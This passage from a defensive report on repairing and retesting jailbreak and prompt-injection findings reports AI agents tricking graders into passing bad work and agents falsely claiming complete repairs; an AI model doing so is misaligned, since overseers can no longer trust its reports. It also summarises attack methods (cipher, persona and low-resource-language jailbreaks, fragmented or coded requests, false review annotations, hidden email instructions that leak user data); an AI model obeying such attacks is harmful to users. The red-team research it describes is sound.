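- Attacks that change how the model picks its words at random fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

The first result is the weakest evidence for a shared weakness, because the new training examples closely resemble that attack and the change is therefore nearly tailored to it. The other two results are stronger evidence. Still, the second family's success rate fell by only half on this set of requests, so it probably exploits something else as well. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary but not sufficient.

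This explanation may not fit a developer's own model today. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a newer training method that keeps suppressing unsafe text well into the answer. From the 20th to the 100th word or word fragment, the suppression is about 2.7 times as strong as with standard training. Whether safety training is shallow may therefore depend on the training method, and a developer can measure how far into an answer its own model still suppresses unsafe text.

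### Shared mechanisms inside the model

Several studies have examined models' internals to see whether different families work in the same way. The evidence for roleplay is fairly consistent. Chua and colleagues found that a persona attack suppresses the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal in place. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests stays strong while the model reads the request but weakens as the answer begins. Reversing selected internal changes caused by the roleplay made the model refuse again.

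In Chua and colleagues' measurements, other families of attack had different effects. Automated rewriting suppressed the harmfulness signal instead of the refusal signal, and code disguise suppressed both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) likewise found that persuasion sometimes gets a model to represent a harmful request as harmless, whereas other methods suppress refusal even though the model may still represent the request as harmful.

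Failures with different mechanisms can share a weakness. Before Chua and colleagues' training, persona prompts suppressed one signal and rewritten prompts suppressed another. After the training, both kinds of prompt activated both signals. The two families shared a loose link between recognising harm and refusing.

Two older studies appear to conflict on how much the families have in common. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) measured how one family of jailbreak shifts a model's internal state, then subtracted that shift while the model processed successful jailbreaks from the same and other families. On four models, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14%, whichever family the shift came from. Subtracting a random shift of the same size left 57% to 71% of the jailbreaks working, which suggests that the families share a mechanism.

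Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether a jailbreak would succeed (*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*). They used 35 attack methods, 300 harmful requests and five models. On attack methods seen in training, the predictions were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two. When the researchers held out one method at a time and tested the classifiers on it, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many classifiers did worse than guessing. They concluded that different methods exploit different features of the prompt.

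Both results can be right. A strong push towards refusal could stop jailbreaks that succeed for different reasons, and Ball and colleagues' subtraction may be such a push. This also limits the shared-weakness test, because fixing several failures with a blunt change is weaker evidence of a shared cause than fixing them with a narrow one.

### New attacks from old parts

A new jailbreak may also belong to a known family because it combines known techniques. In Wei and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, the best combination worked on 94% of the prompts, while its main components worked on 22% to 38% when used alone. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), most of the annotated jailbreak conversations were labeled with more than one technique. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen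 used ciphers, and some combined several strategies. The researchers chose the collection for variety, so it can't show how common combinations are among real attackers.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested combinations of attack techniques on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One known technique succeeded in one of seven categories of harm when used alone, and in five when combined with two others. They describe the model as defended against each technique individually, but they tested only one of the three alone, so the results don't show how much of the increase came from the combination itself.

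A developer diagnosing a new attack should look up each of its parts in the log. If the developer has already fixed two of the parts separately but they still work together, the earlier fixes may have blocked the usual form of each attack without repairing the underlying weakness. Recording the pair as an entirely new kind of attack would be a mistake.

### Whether there is a cause to find

Some people would object that this procedure borrows too much from ordinary engineering. A model's refusals come from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, so there may be no separate broken part, unlike a software flaw, which is in particular lines of code.

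Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, accept part of this. They argue that jailbreaks may succeed for different reasons, and that even one strategy may work for violence but not for cyberattacks, so they look for the cause of each jailbreak separately. They compare the model's internal state on the jailbreak with its state on the plain request, which it refuses. They then copy interpretable pieces of the second state into the first, one at a time, until the model refuses the jailbreak too. On a Llama model, this took six changes on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. Individual jailbreaks therefore seem to have fairly compact causes, but different jailbreaks may require different changes.

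A cause need only predict failures to be useful. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) analysed 35,000 jailbreak attempts on seven models, using 37 features that a person can identify by reading the prompt, such as the number of steps in the task. It estimated which features directly cause harmful answers. Attacks strengthened using those features succeeded significantly more often on public tests. The study covered only attacks built from templates, but within that range the causes it identified predicted new failures. Similarly, the team with the Welsh finding can predict what will happen in Basque without knowing which parts of the network are responsible.

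This reply seems right, but a proposed cause can predict failures well and still be only a proxy for the real one. Perhaps the safeguards fail wherever the safety training had few examples, and less widely used languages are just the first such case anyone tested. The Basque prediction would succeed under either explanation. Before concluding that language is the cause, the team should also test a specialised technical notation with few safety examples, which would distinguish the two.

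### Variant analysis in software

In software security, searching elsewhere for flaws similar to a reported one is called variant analysis. Stone (2022), writing for Project Zero, a security research team at Google, distinguishes this from root cause analysis, which finds the underlying flaw and how it may have got there. Patch analysis then checks whether a proposed fix covers the root cause.

When software makers skip this work, attackers can exploit variants of flaws that have already been patched. Stone counted such variants among zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reported that a quarter of that year's zero-days were closely related to publicly known flaws. Of the 18 that defenders had caught in use and disclosed in 2022 by 15 June, at least nine were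 variants of patched flaws. For the full year, *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023) counted 17 variants out of 41. These figures cover only detected attacks. Attackers who reuse old flaws may be easier to catch, in which case the true share would be lower.

The variants in the 2022 count had different causes. The fixes for a Windows flaw and a Chromium flaw blocked the paths that the sample attacks took but left the root causes, so attackers reached the same flaws by other paths. An iOS fix checked that a size wasn't too large but not that it wasn't too small. In two other cases, the original fix later stopped working. A better diagnosis might have prevented the first three variants, but the last two needed tests to detect when a fix stopped working.

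A software analyst who understands a flaw can search the code for the same pattern and list the places where it occurs. An AI team investigating a jailbreak can only sample the model's behaviour, so it ends up with a suspected cause that has survived some tests. AI teams can still easily follow one of Stone's recommendations, which is to tell the person who reported the flaw how they plan to fix it, early enough for that person to check whether the fix addresses the cause.

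## Choosing between a point fix and a wider repair

The team with the Welsh jailbreak now has a diagnosis. The request classifier works only in English, and the refusal training doesn't cover less widely used languages. The team has at least five possible repairs, listed here from narrowest to widest with rough guesses for this invented case:

| Repair | Time needed | Legitimate requests refused | What it probably stops |
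|---|---|---|---|
| Block the known prompt | Hours | Almost none | That prompt and light edits of it |
| Train the classifier on generated variants | Days | Few | Forbidden requests in whatever languages the variants cover |
| Block all requests in languages the classifier can't handle | Days | Everything in those languages | Any attack written in those languages |
| Add a layer that translates each answer and checks it | Weeks | Some, where the translation is poor | Attacks in any language that translates well |
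| Remove detailed chemistry from the public version | Weeks or months | Detailed questions from students and chemists | Most attempts to get chemical weapons help, however worded |

### Blocking an attack and its variants

A filter that matches the known prompt is quick to write and rarely blocks innocent users, but an attacker who rewords the prompt may get past it. To cover rewordings too, a developer can have a language model write many prompts in the style of the attack and train a classifier on them.

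*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested both ideas on six families of jailbreak. The defender saw as few as one successful example from each family. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per family, applying the same trick to other forbidden requests. One defence turned the imitations into text-matching patterns, and another used them to retrain the classifier that screens requests. The researchers then attacked both defences with new requests from each family and with an altered form of each family that the defender had never seen, such as one using a different cipher.

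Averaged over three models, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the original forms and 93.6% on the altered ones, while refusing very few additional harmless requests. The text patterns reduced the rate more than fifteenfold on the original forms but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. When the classifier learned from only the original examples, about 12% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set of imitations.

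These results are evidence that a repair can generalise within a family. They provide little evidence about whether it would work on a seventh family, because the defender had an example from every family in the test. The researchers also fixed the altered forms in advance, so nobody adapted their attacks to the retrained classifier, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it. For the Welsh finding, the breadth of the repair depends heavily on the instructions to the model that writes the variants. If it writes only in Welsh, the classifier may not improve on other languages.

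### Widening what a classifier blocks

A developer can also make an existing classifier stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. A jailbreak that makes a forbidden request look slightly more innocent may then only move it into the margin, where it is still blocked. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier may unlock only requests from the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and from a universal one.

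A wider repair leads to more refusals. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models, and the system passes blocked requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

A repair aimed at one technique can still affect harmless requests. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and their finding led to the model's brief suspension. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in their report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants.

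When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The alternative, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. To narrow the block, the researchers then rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In testing, the August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

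A wide repair can be fast if the developer accepts refusing many harmless requests for a while. Loosening it later changes the system again, so test results from the strict version may not apply. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no figures for how well it resists jailbreaks.

A wider margin helps only if the classifier can roughly identify what a request is about, and the classifier in the Welsh case can't. Making it stricter about chemistry would frustrate English-speaking chemists without fixing the failure on Welsh requests.

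### Redesigning a layer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard layer that Anthropic built from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. Language models generate training examples from the rules, and the developers vary the examples by translating them, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new kind of harm, the developers edit the rules and generate new examples.

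A prototype held up well against human red-teamers. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it, for a reward of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. Nobody submitted one that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product.

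A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 24%. Automated tests on chemical weapons questions used jailbreak techniques that had played no part in generating the training data, and this version cut their success rate from 86% to under 5%. However, the red-teamers had spent their 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, not this version. A safety case that cited both those hours and the 0.38-point increase would be combining evidence of one system's robustness with another system's effect on refusals.

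Government testers then found weaknesses in several versions of the classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Two of the findings led to different kinds of repair:

- Testers got past early classifiers with false annotations, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the text. Anthropic says it has "patched these vulnerabilities".
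- Testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers missed them. Anthropic says that "rather than simply patching this individual exploit" it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class.

The contrast is informative but less clear than it looks, because "patched" could mean that Anthropic blocked particular phrases or that it trained the classifiers to ignore any claim about prior review, which would be a much wider repair. Anthropic doesn't say which it did, describe the new structure, or explain why it treated the two findings differently.

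*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives a clearer account of one redesign at Anthropic. Further testing had revealed two types of attack on the older classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text and has the model put them together. In the other, the model answers in code words or metaphors that make sense only to someone who has read the request. The classifier that checked answers never received the request, so it could not decode some of these answers however much training it had.

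The original developers anticipated this problem and trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up a coded conversation, but some attempts still got through. The redesign replaced that classifier with one that checks the answer together with the request. The improvement came from letting the classifier see both, and it required no special training for the new task.

The red-teamers had eight target questions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets at least half the detail of an unprotected model on more than five of them:

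| System | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer checked together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Same, with a cheap first screening | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal state | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

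Refusals fell by about half after the redesign, because a classifier with more information can block fewer harmless requests and miss fewer harmful ones. The gain in security is less certain. If the first two systems were equally hard to break, a gap as large as 13 flaws against 2 would turn up by chance about one time in four. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, a result that would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. But the target questions and bounties changed between tests, and the systems protected different models. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks in the version with lightweight screening, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

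These attacks also make the model less capable. Two of them cut a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic still thought the attacks were worth a redesign. Because the loss varied so much between attacks, they thought attackers could probably find versions that reduced the model's capability less.

A developer can apply the same test to other findings by asking whether the layer that failed had the information it needed. If it did, more or better training examples may be enough, but otherwise they leave the underlying weakness in place. The Welsh classifier receives the full text of each request but hasn't learned the language, so training on variants in many languages is a reasonable first attempt.

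### Sharing fixes between systems

A fix for one finding can become a wider repair if other systems share the faulty part. The best measurements of this come from a neighbouring field, the automatic grading of AI agents' solutions to programming tasks. Agents sometimes trick the grading programs into passing work that doesn't solve the task. In each round of *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), a "hacker" model looks for such a trick, a "fixer" model changes the grader to block it, and the researchers check that the grader still accepts a legitimate solution. Fixers add any change that could help with other tasks to a shared pool.

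On KernelBench, where every task uses the same grader, publicly known tricks succeeded 62% of the time before the repairs and never afterwards. The researchers examined the final grader for one task and found that every defence in it came from work on 13 other tasks. The pool and letting the hacker read the grader's code both contributed to the result. With neither, the success rate fell only to 52%. With the pool alone it fell to 6%, and with code access alone to 2%.

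Terminal Bench tasks have more varied graders and share only some standard code. Known tricks fell from 50% to 39% there. A few tasks were beyond repair. One asks the agent to overwrite a file securely before deleting it, but the grader, like the old answer classifier, lacks the information to tell this apart from ordinary deletion, so someone would have to redesign the test environment.

The study also shows that repairs can damage ordinary use without anyone noticing. On KernelBench, the researchers saved money by checking each repair against a single reference solution. The final grader blocked every trick, but it also rejected every honest solution that used the standard method from the task instructions. An extra round of repairs fixed this, and the grader still blocked the tricks. On Terminal Bench, where a model attempted each task honestly after every repair, the acceptance rate for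 honest solutions still fell from 76% to 65%.

Graders are ordinary code, unlike a language model's refusals, so the percentages don't transfer to jailbreaks, but the comparison between the two benchmarks probably does. If a company runs the same classifier in front of ten products, repairing the classifier can help all ten, while a fix to one product's instructions helps only that product.

### Removing the capability or restricting access

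All the repairs so far depend on recognising an attack. A developer can avoid relying on this by making sure the system has nothing dangerous to disclose. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an email-summarising assistant that a scammer can attack by hiding instructions in a message. They advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output, including any private information it has received. An assistant without access to private files can't leak them, even if it doesn't recognise the attack.

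Restricting access keeps the capability but limits who can use it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On Fable 5, Anthropic expects to keep blocking work such as writing exploits until it has better ways to limit that work to trustworthy users. Many security professionals do this work every day, so the block greatly hinders legitimate users. Biologists who develop drugs are in a similar position.

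A reviewer should check whether the fix has removed the capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the public version still has the dangerous abilities behind its classifiers, and a universal jailbreak could expose them. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model protects only against attacks that the classifiers catch.

### Whether any set of safeguards can be complete

In June 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which, roughly, any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST concludes that developers can't patch a model once and expect it to stay secure. It recommends continuous red-teaming and updates,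 along with preparations to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

The advice is sensible, but the proof doesn't establish the claim behind it. The proof relies on a true statement that a safeguard can't verify, which is that every program that outputs a particular forbidden prompt is longer than some given length. That is a fact about how far the prompt can be compressed. A safeguard can block the prompt without verifying this, so it doesn't follow that any prompt gets through. For example, a rule that refuses every request is a finite guardrail, and no prompt gets past it. The difficulty is refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and the proof doesn't use that condition.

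Experience supports the conclusion better than the proof does. People keep finding jailbreaks in systems that developers have worked hard to protect, and Anthropic thinks making a model fully robust is probably impossible. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite separate theoretical work, which found that a long enough prompt can elicit any output a model has some chance of producing.

Even if the proof's conclusion is right, it doesn't favour wider repairs over point fixes, because a system has a finite set of safeguards after either one. The two kinds of repair differ in how many attacks remain and how much effort it takes to find them, but the proof doesn't address either difference. Vassilev thinks adding rules for newly discovered prompts may help, since attacks on the old rules may fail against the new ones.

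The conclusion is a reason not to make a top-level claim that an assistant will refuse every forbidden request, and to keep the team that handles new findings even after a successful redesign. It is also a reason for developers to consider removing capabilities, because Vassilev's result applies only to systems that contain something an attacker could extract with a prompt.

### What point fixes are good for

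Sometimes a point fix is enough. During the red-teaming of the prototype constitutional classifiers, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug. The system kept sending up to 128 words or word fragments after the classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, since it had already flagged the answer correctly.

More often, a point fix gives the developer time to work on a wider repair. Peng and colleagues argue that fast fixes work best when each failure does little harm, so that the developer can respond before the damage adds up. The developer has time to respond if an attacker needs dozens of answers over several weeks, but they think fast fixes alone may not be enough if the attacker needs only one. Fast fixes also depend on learning of new jailbreaks before malicious users have made much use of them.

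Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft want repeated break-fix rounds to raise the cost of an attack well above what the attacker stands to gain. That works if each fix removes an easy attack and the next one is harder to find. If an attacker can get round each fix in ten minutes by switching languages, fifty fixes add about a day's work. The team also warns that fixes can introduce new risks and suggests that attackers and defenders work together continuously. It hopes that attacks with hidden instructions will decline like buffer overflows, a software flaw that was common in the early 2000s. But it credits the decline of buffer overflows to layered defences and designs that put security first, which are wider repairs.

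A developer rarely has to choose only one repair. For the Welsh finding, the team could block the prompt on the first day and refuse all requests in Welsh and Basque, the two languages in which both layers failed. This would burden Welsh and Basque speakers, but even one useful answer about chemical weapons may be unacceptable. Within a week or two, the team could retrain the classifier on variants in thirty languages and test whether the language block can be lifted. If the retrained classifier still missed too much, the team would then add the translation layer.

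A team that works in this order may never get to the later steps. Once the prompt is blocked, the finding looks closed and other work seems more urgent. The team can guard against this by giving the wider repair its own log entry, with an owner and a deadline. Before making each change, it should also write down which attacks the change should stop and which it will probably miss, so that the red team has a specific prediction to test.

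## Retesting the repaired system

Suppose the team with the Welsh finding has retrained its classifier on variants in thirty languages. It predicts that forbidden requests will now fail in most other languages too. The red team can check the repair with four tests, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Test | In the Welsh case | What the developer may say if every attack fails |
|---|---|---|
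| Original attack | Send the recorded request again, many times | This request no longer works on this version |
| Edited variants | Reword the request, change its topic, make it longer | Close copies of this attack mostly fail |
| Held-out attacks from the same family | Use languages that played no part in the repair | The repair also stops attacks of this kind that its builders never used |
| Adaptive retest | Tell skilled testers how the repair works and pay them to beat it | Testers with this skill, knowledge and budget didn't get through |

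Even a clean adaptive retest supports much less than the refusal subclaim, which covers every wording anyone might try.

A detector that does well on one test can fail the next. In a small single-author study, *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested programs that detect malicious instructions hidden in text. One detector had a perfect score on examples generated for the project but caught none of the 30 attacks in a set of new documents. Another caught 19 of 20 static attacks, but none of 20 once the attacker knew how it worked.

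The first test is easy to run, but its result is easy to misread. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), a study of software repair, classifies each replayed attack as successful, blocked by the patch, or inconclusive. Timeouts and broken test equipment count as inconclusive, because otherwise a crashed test would look like a successful repair. A tester could make the same mistake with an assistant, since a server error contains no forbidden answer.

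### Giving edited copies to several testers

The example misuse safety case includes a version of the second test. In it, a hypothetical developer retrains the assistant and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours and needs to know how much this helps. Clymer and colleagues point out two difficulties.

Red-team tests and real attacks differ in timing. A real attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can use only a few answers a day, because other parts of the plan take up the rest of the day. A patch the next morning may therefore remove most of the jailbreak's value. But a red-teamer with a prepared list of requests could get through the whole list before the patch arrives. So the developer patches after 24 hours or once the red-teamer has as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day, whichever comes first.

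The other difficulty is that jailbreaks may be rare. If the red team finds one in three months, the developer sees the patching process succeed or fail only once. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing that jailbreak into several variants and giving each to a different red-teamer, with each variant treated as a separate "what if" scenario. With ten red-teamers, the developer gets ten measurements of how much an attacker gains despite the patching.

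This makes the estimate less erratic, but all ten testers start from the same discovery. If the jailbreak disguises its request as harmless-looking text, the ten results measure how well patching copes with that disguise, not with roleplay or requests in Welsh. If patching happens to work unusually well on disguised text, all ten results will be too optimistic.

The red-teamers in this plan also have an incentive to beat the patching, so some may try attacks very different from the copy they received, which would make the exercise partly adaptive. Still, to support the safety case's claim that its estimate of patching is cautious, the developer would need starting jailbreaks from several families.

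### Software patches that stop only the first exploit

Two software studies from October 2026 measured what happens when an attacker targets a program again after it is patched. Iranmanesh and colleagues used 101 publicly recorded flaws. For each one, an AI agent wrote an exploit (an input that takes advantage of the flaw), and a second agent changed the program until that exploit failed. The first agent then attacked the patched program through the same flaw. Each new exploit that worked became a test for the next patch.

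In 41 of the 101 runs (41%), the attacker got past a patch that had already blocked the first exploit. Later rounds weren't much harder for it. Among runs that reached the second, third and fourth rounds, it found another bypass in 37%, 53% and 50%, although the last two figures come from only 15 and 8 runs. With the other three models tested, the attacker found a bypass in 31% to 47% of runs. The system checked that each new exploit worked and wasn't a plain repeat, but some may have used the same route in another encoding, so 41% is an upper bound on how often the attacker found a different bypass.

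Iranmanesh and colleagues also tested the patches on held-out exploits, which were written by people and hidden from both agents. Patches made in a single attempt blocked on average 78.1% of the held-out exploits that the official fix blocks. Repeated attack and repair raised this to 84.7%. For 40 of the flaws, the researchers had exploits that still worked after the official fix. The repeated process blocked 62.5% of these exploits, compared with 42.1% for a single attempt.

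Attacking the patched program again led to detectably better patches, but giving the patching agent a working exploit did not. For one flaw, the exploit even seems to have narrowed the repair. The agent that had it closed the route the exploit used, while an agent with only a description of the flaw closed a broader set of routes. A developer who gives the repair team only a recorded jailbreak risks a similarly narrow repair.

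The other study, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), used flaws with no public fix that an agent could look up. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code, but a round also counted as an attacker win if the repair stopped the program from building or working properly. The rounds were not independent, since the same agents continued from one round to the next with the same evolving software. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins were real bypasses.

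Heldt and colleagues also looked at 524 intervals between code changes in which the first exploit no longer worked. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit did. The intervals weren't independent and included half-finished repairs. The study also gives a reason to have someone other than the repairer run the retest. On the nonpublic flaws, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 of the records checked, and 9 of those repairs got less than full marks.

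The percentages from these studies don't apply to language models. In software, a correct fix can close a flaw permanently. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a library for unpacking archives whose 2016 fix stopped the reported attack but left a way into certain neighbouring folders. The maintainers closed that gap in 2025 by putting the check at the right boundary. Nobody can locate an equivalent boundary in a language model. Attackers in the two studies could also read the patched code, whereas someone attacking a commercial assistant usually sees only its answers.

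A clean result is also less reassuring for language models than for software, because an automated attacker that finds nothing may just be weak. The AI agents used as attackers in the software studies found many flaws, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert humans still routinely outperformed automated attacks against language models.

The warning against using the same attack both to guide a repair and to judge it does carry over to language models, where there is direct evidence of how badly misleading that practice can be.

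### Adaptive attacks on language models

Google DeepMind nearly misjudged one of its own repairs. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material to make the model send them the user's private data. The team trained Gemini 2.5 on many such attacks, with examples of the right response.

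They first replayed 1,799 prompts built to work on the previous model, Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They then let three automated attack methods develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, in one email task and one calendar task. Averaged over the six combinations, success fell from 89% on the old model to 42% on the new one. The best attack on the calendar task still worked 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have wrongly concluded that the model was more robust than it is. (The replay covered different tasks, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference between 18% and 42%.)

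The replay was already a held-out test with respect to tools, because those in the 1,799 prompts had not appeared in training. It was not held out with respect to attack methods, since the same methods had produced both the training examples and the test attacks. Shi and colleagues say that any protection against other methods is unquantifiable. Similarly, testing the Welsh repair on ten new languages would show whether the classifier can handle new languages, but not whether it can handle Welsh mixed with disguised text.

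Old attacks are still worth replaying. In earlier tests of eight add-on defences for Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones in eight of 24 combinations of defence and attack method. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attack program poor feedback to learn from but are still easy to beat with an attack developed elsewhere.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it. Reported attack success rates had originally been near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that rearrange or mark up the prompt, the success rate rose from about 1% to above 95%. In a competition with over 500 human participants, attacks succeeded in every scenario.

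Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave themselves a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how hard it is to beat. A safety case that depends on how hard a defence is to beat needs evidence of that difficulty, so the adaptive retest should record the hours and money spent as well as the success rate. Attacks can be cheap, as when Shi and colleagues produced highly successful ones against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for under $10 each.

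Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly pointed the same way:

- He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested existing defences on a small open model. The success rate of the best attack on each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. They ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, selected as vulnerable, so the selection may account for part of the increase.
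- In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), one adaptive jailbreak method succeeded 98% of the time without a defence. Two defences reduced this to 97.9% and 93.4%.
- *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts how researchers with access to a model's internals broke another published defence completely. They needed only three changes to the attack in its original evaluation.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reran its original attacker against the finished guard with the same settings and number of attempts, which makes the comparison fair. The attacker's success rate fell in all six risk categories. It dropped from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on private data, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the most difficult category. Reporting only the average would hide how little the guard helped there.

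He and colleagues trained their own defence on deliberately varied attacks. It has the model reason about whether each action follows from the user's request. None of the six adaptive attack methods they tested succeeded more than 10% of the time. This is encouraging, but they ran the tests themselves, and most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked good in their inventors' tests. An outside team should try to break this defence next.

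Some wider repairs limit an agent from outside the model, for instance by blocking certain actions after it has read untrusted text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that developers still judge these systems mostly on fixed sets of attacks, and that the field has no standard, independent adaptive test for them.

A developer that can't attack one layer adaptively can at least disclose this. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does so for the one defence that its researchers lacked the resources to test with an informed attacker.

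### New failures and lost usefulness

The retest also has to include harmless requests, such as chemistry homework in Welsh and Basque, and compare the answers before and after the repair.

For agents, He and colleagues measure three things: how often attacks succeed, how often the agent completes the user's task during an attack, and how often it completes the task when there is no attack. An email assistant that gives up at the first suspicious message does very well on the first measure but very badly on the second. A defense can also flag more harmless text. One of Munirathinam's detectors greatly improved detection on one set of attacks but increased false alarms from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless texts.

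A general measure of quality can miss such losses. Shi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. That is good evidence that the training didn't make the model worse overall, but little evidence of whether the model still forwards a private document when the document's owner really wants it to.

The repair may also introduce new weaknesses. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested defences that work on the user's prompt. Every defence for single messages made some attack more successful in at least one case, and the largest change in the study was an increase in attack success. Results on single messages also did not predict results in longer conversations for any of the six models. A team that repairs the handling of single messages should therefore test conversations too, even if the original finding involved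 only one message.

New versions of a model can have the same problem. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested the same expert-built attacks on two versions of Grok. Ten of the attacks were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons requests on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, which a retest of biology alone would have missed.

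Two checks from software repair would also suit AI systems. Iranmanesh and colleagues replay all earlier exploits at the end and reject a patch that reopens any of them. They also have people review each patch that passes the automatic checks, looking for damaged functions, weakened security or tampering with the tests. With one of the four models, reviewers rejected 26 patches that had passed. A language model has no short patch to read, but a person can read the new training examples and a sample of changed answers.

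### What zero failures can show

Even if every attack in a retest fails, some attacks of the same kind may still work. If *p* is the true share that would succeed, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, since any higher success rate would make it even less likely that every attack fails. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is very close to 3/*n* once *n* is above about 30. When every attack fails, the upper bound is about 10% for 30 attacks, 1% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000.

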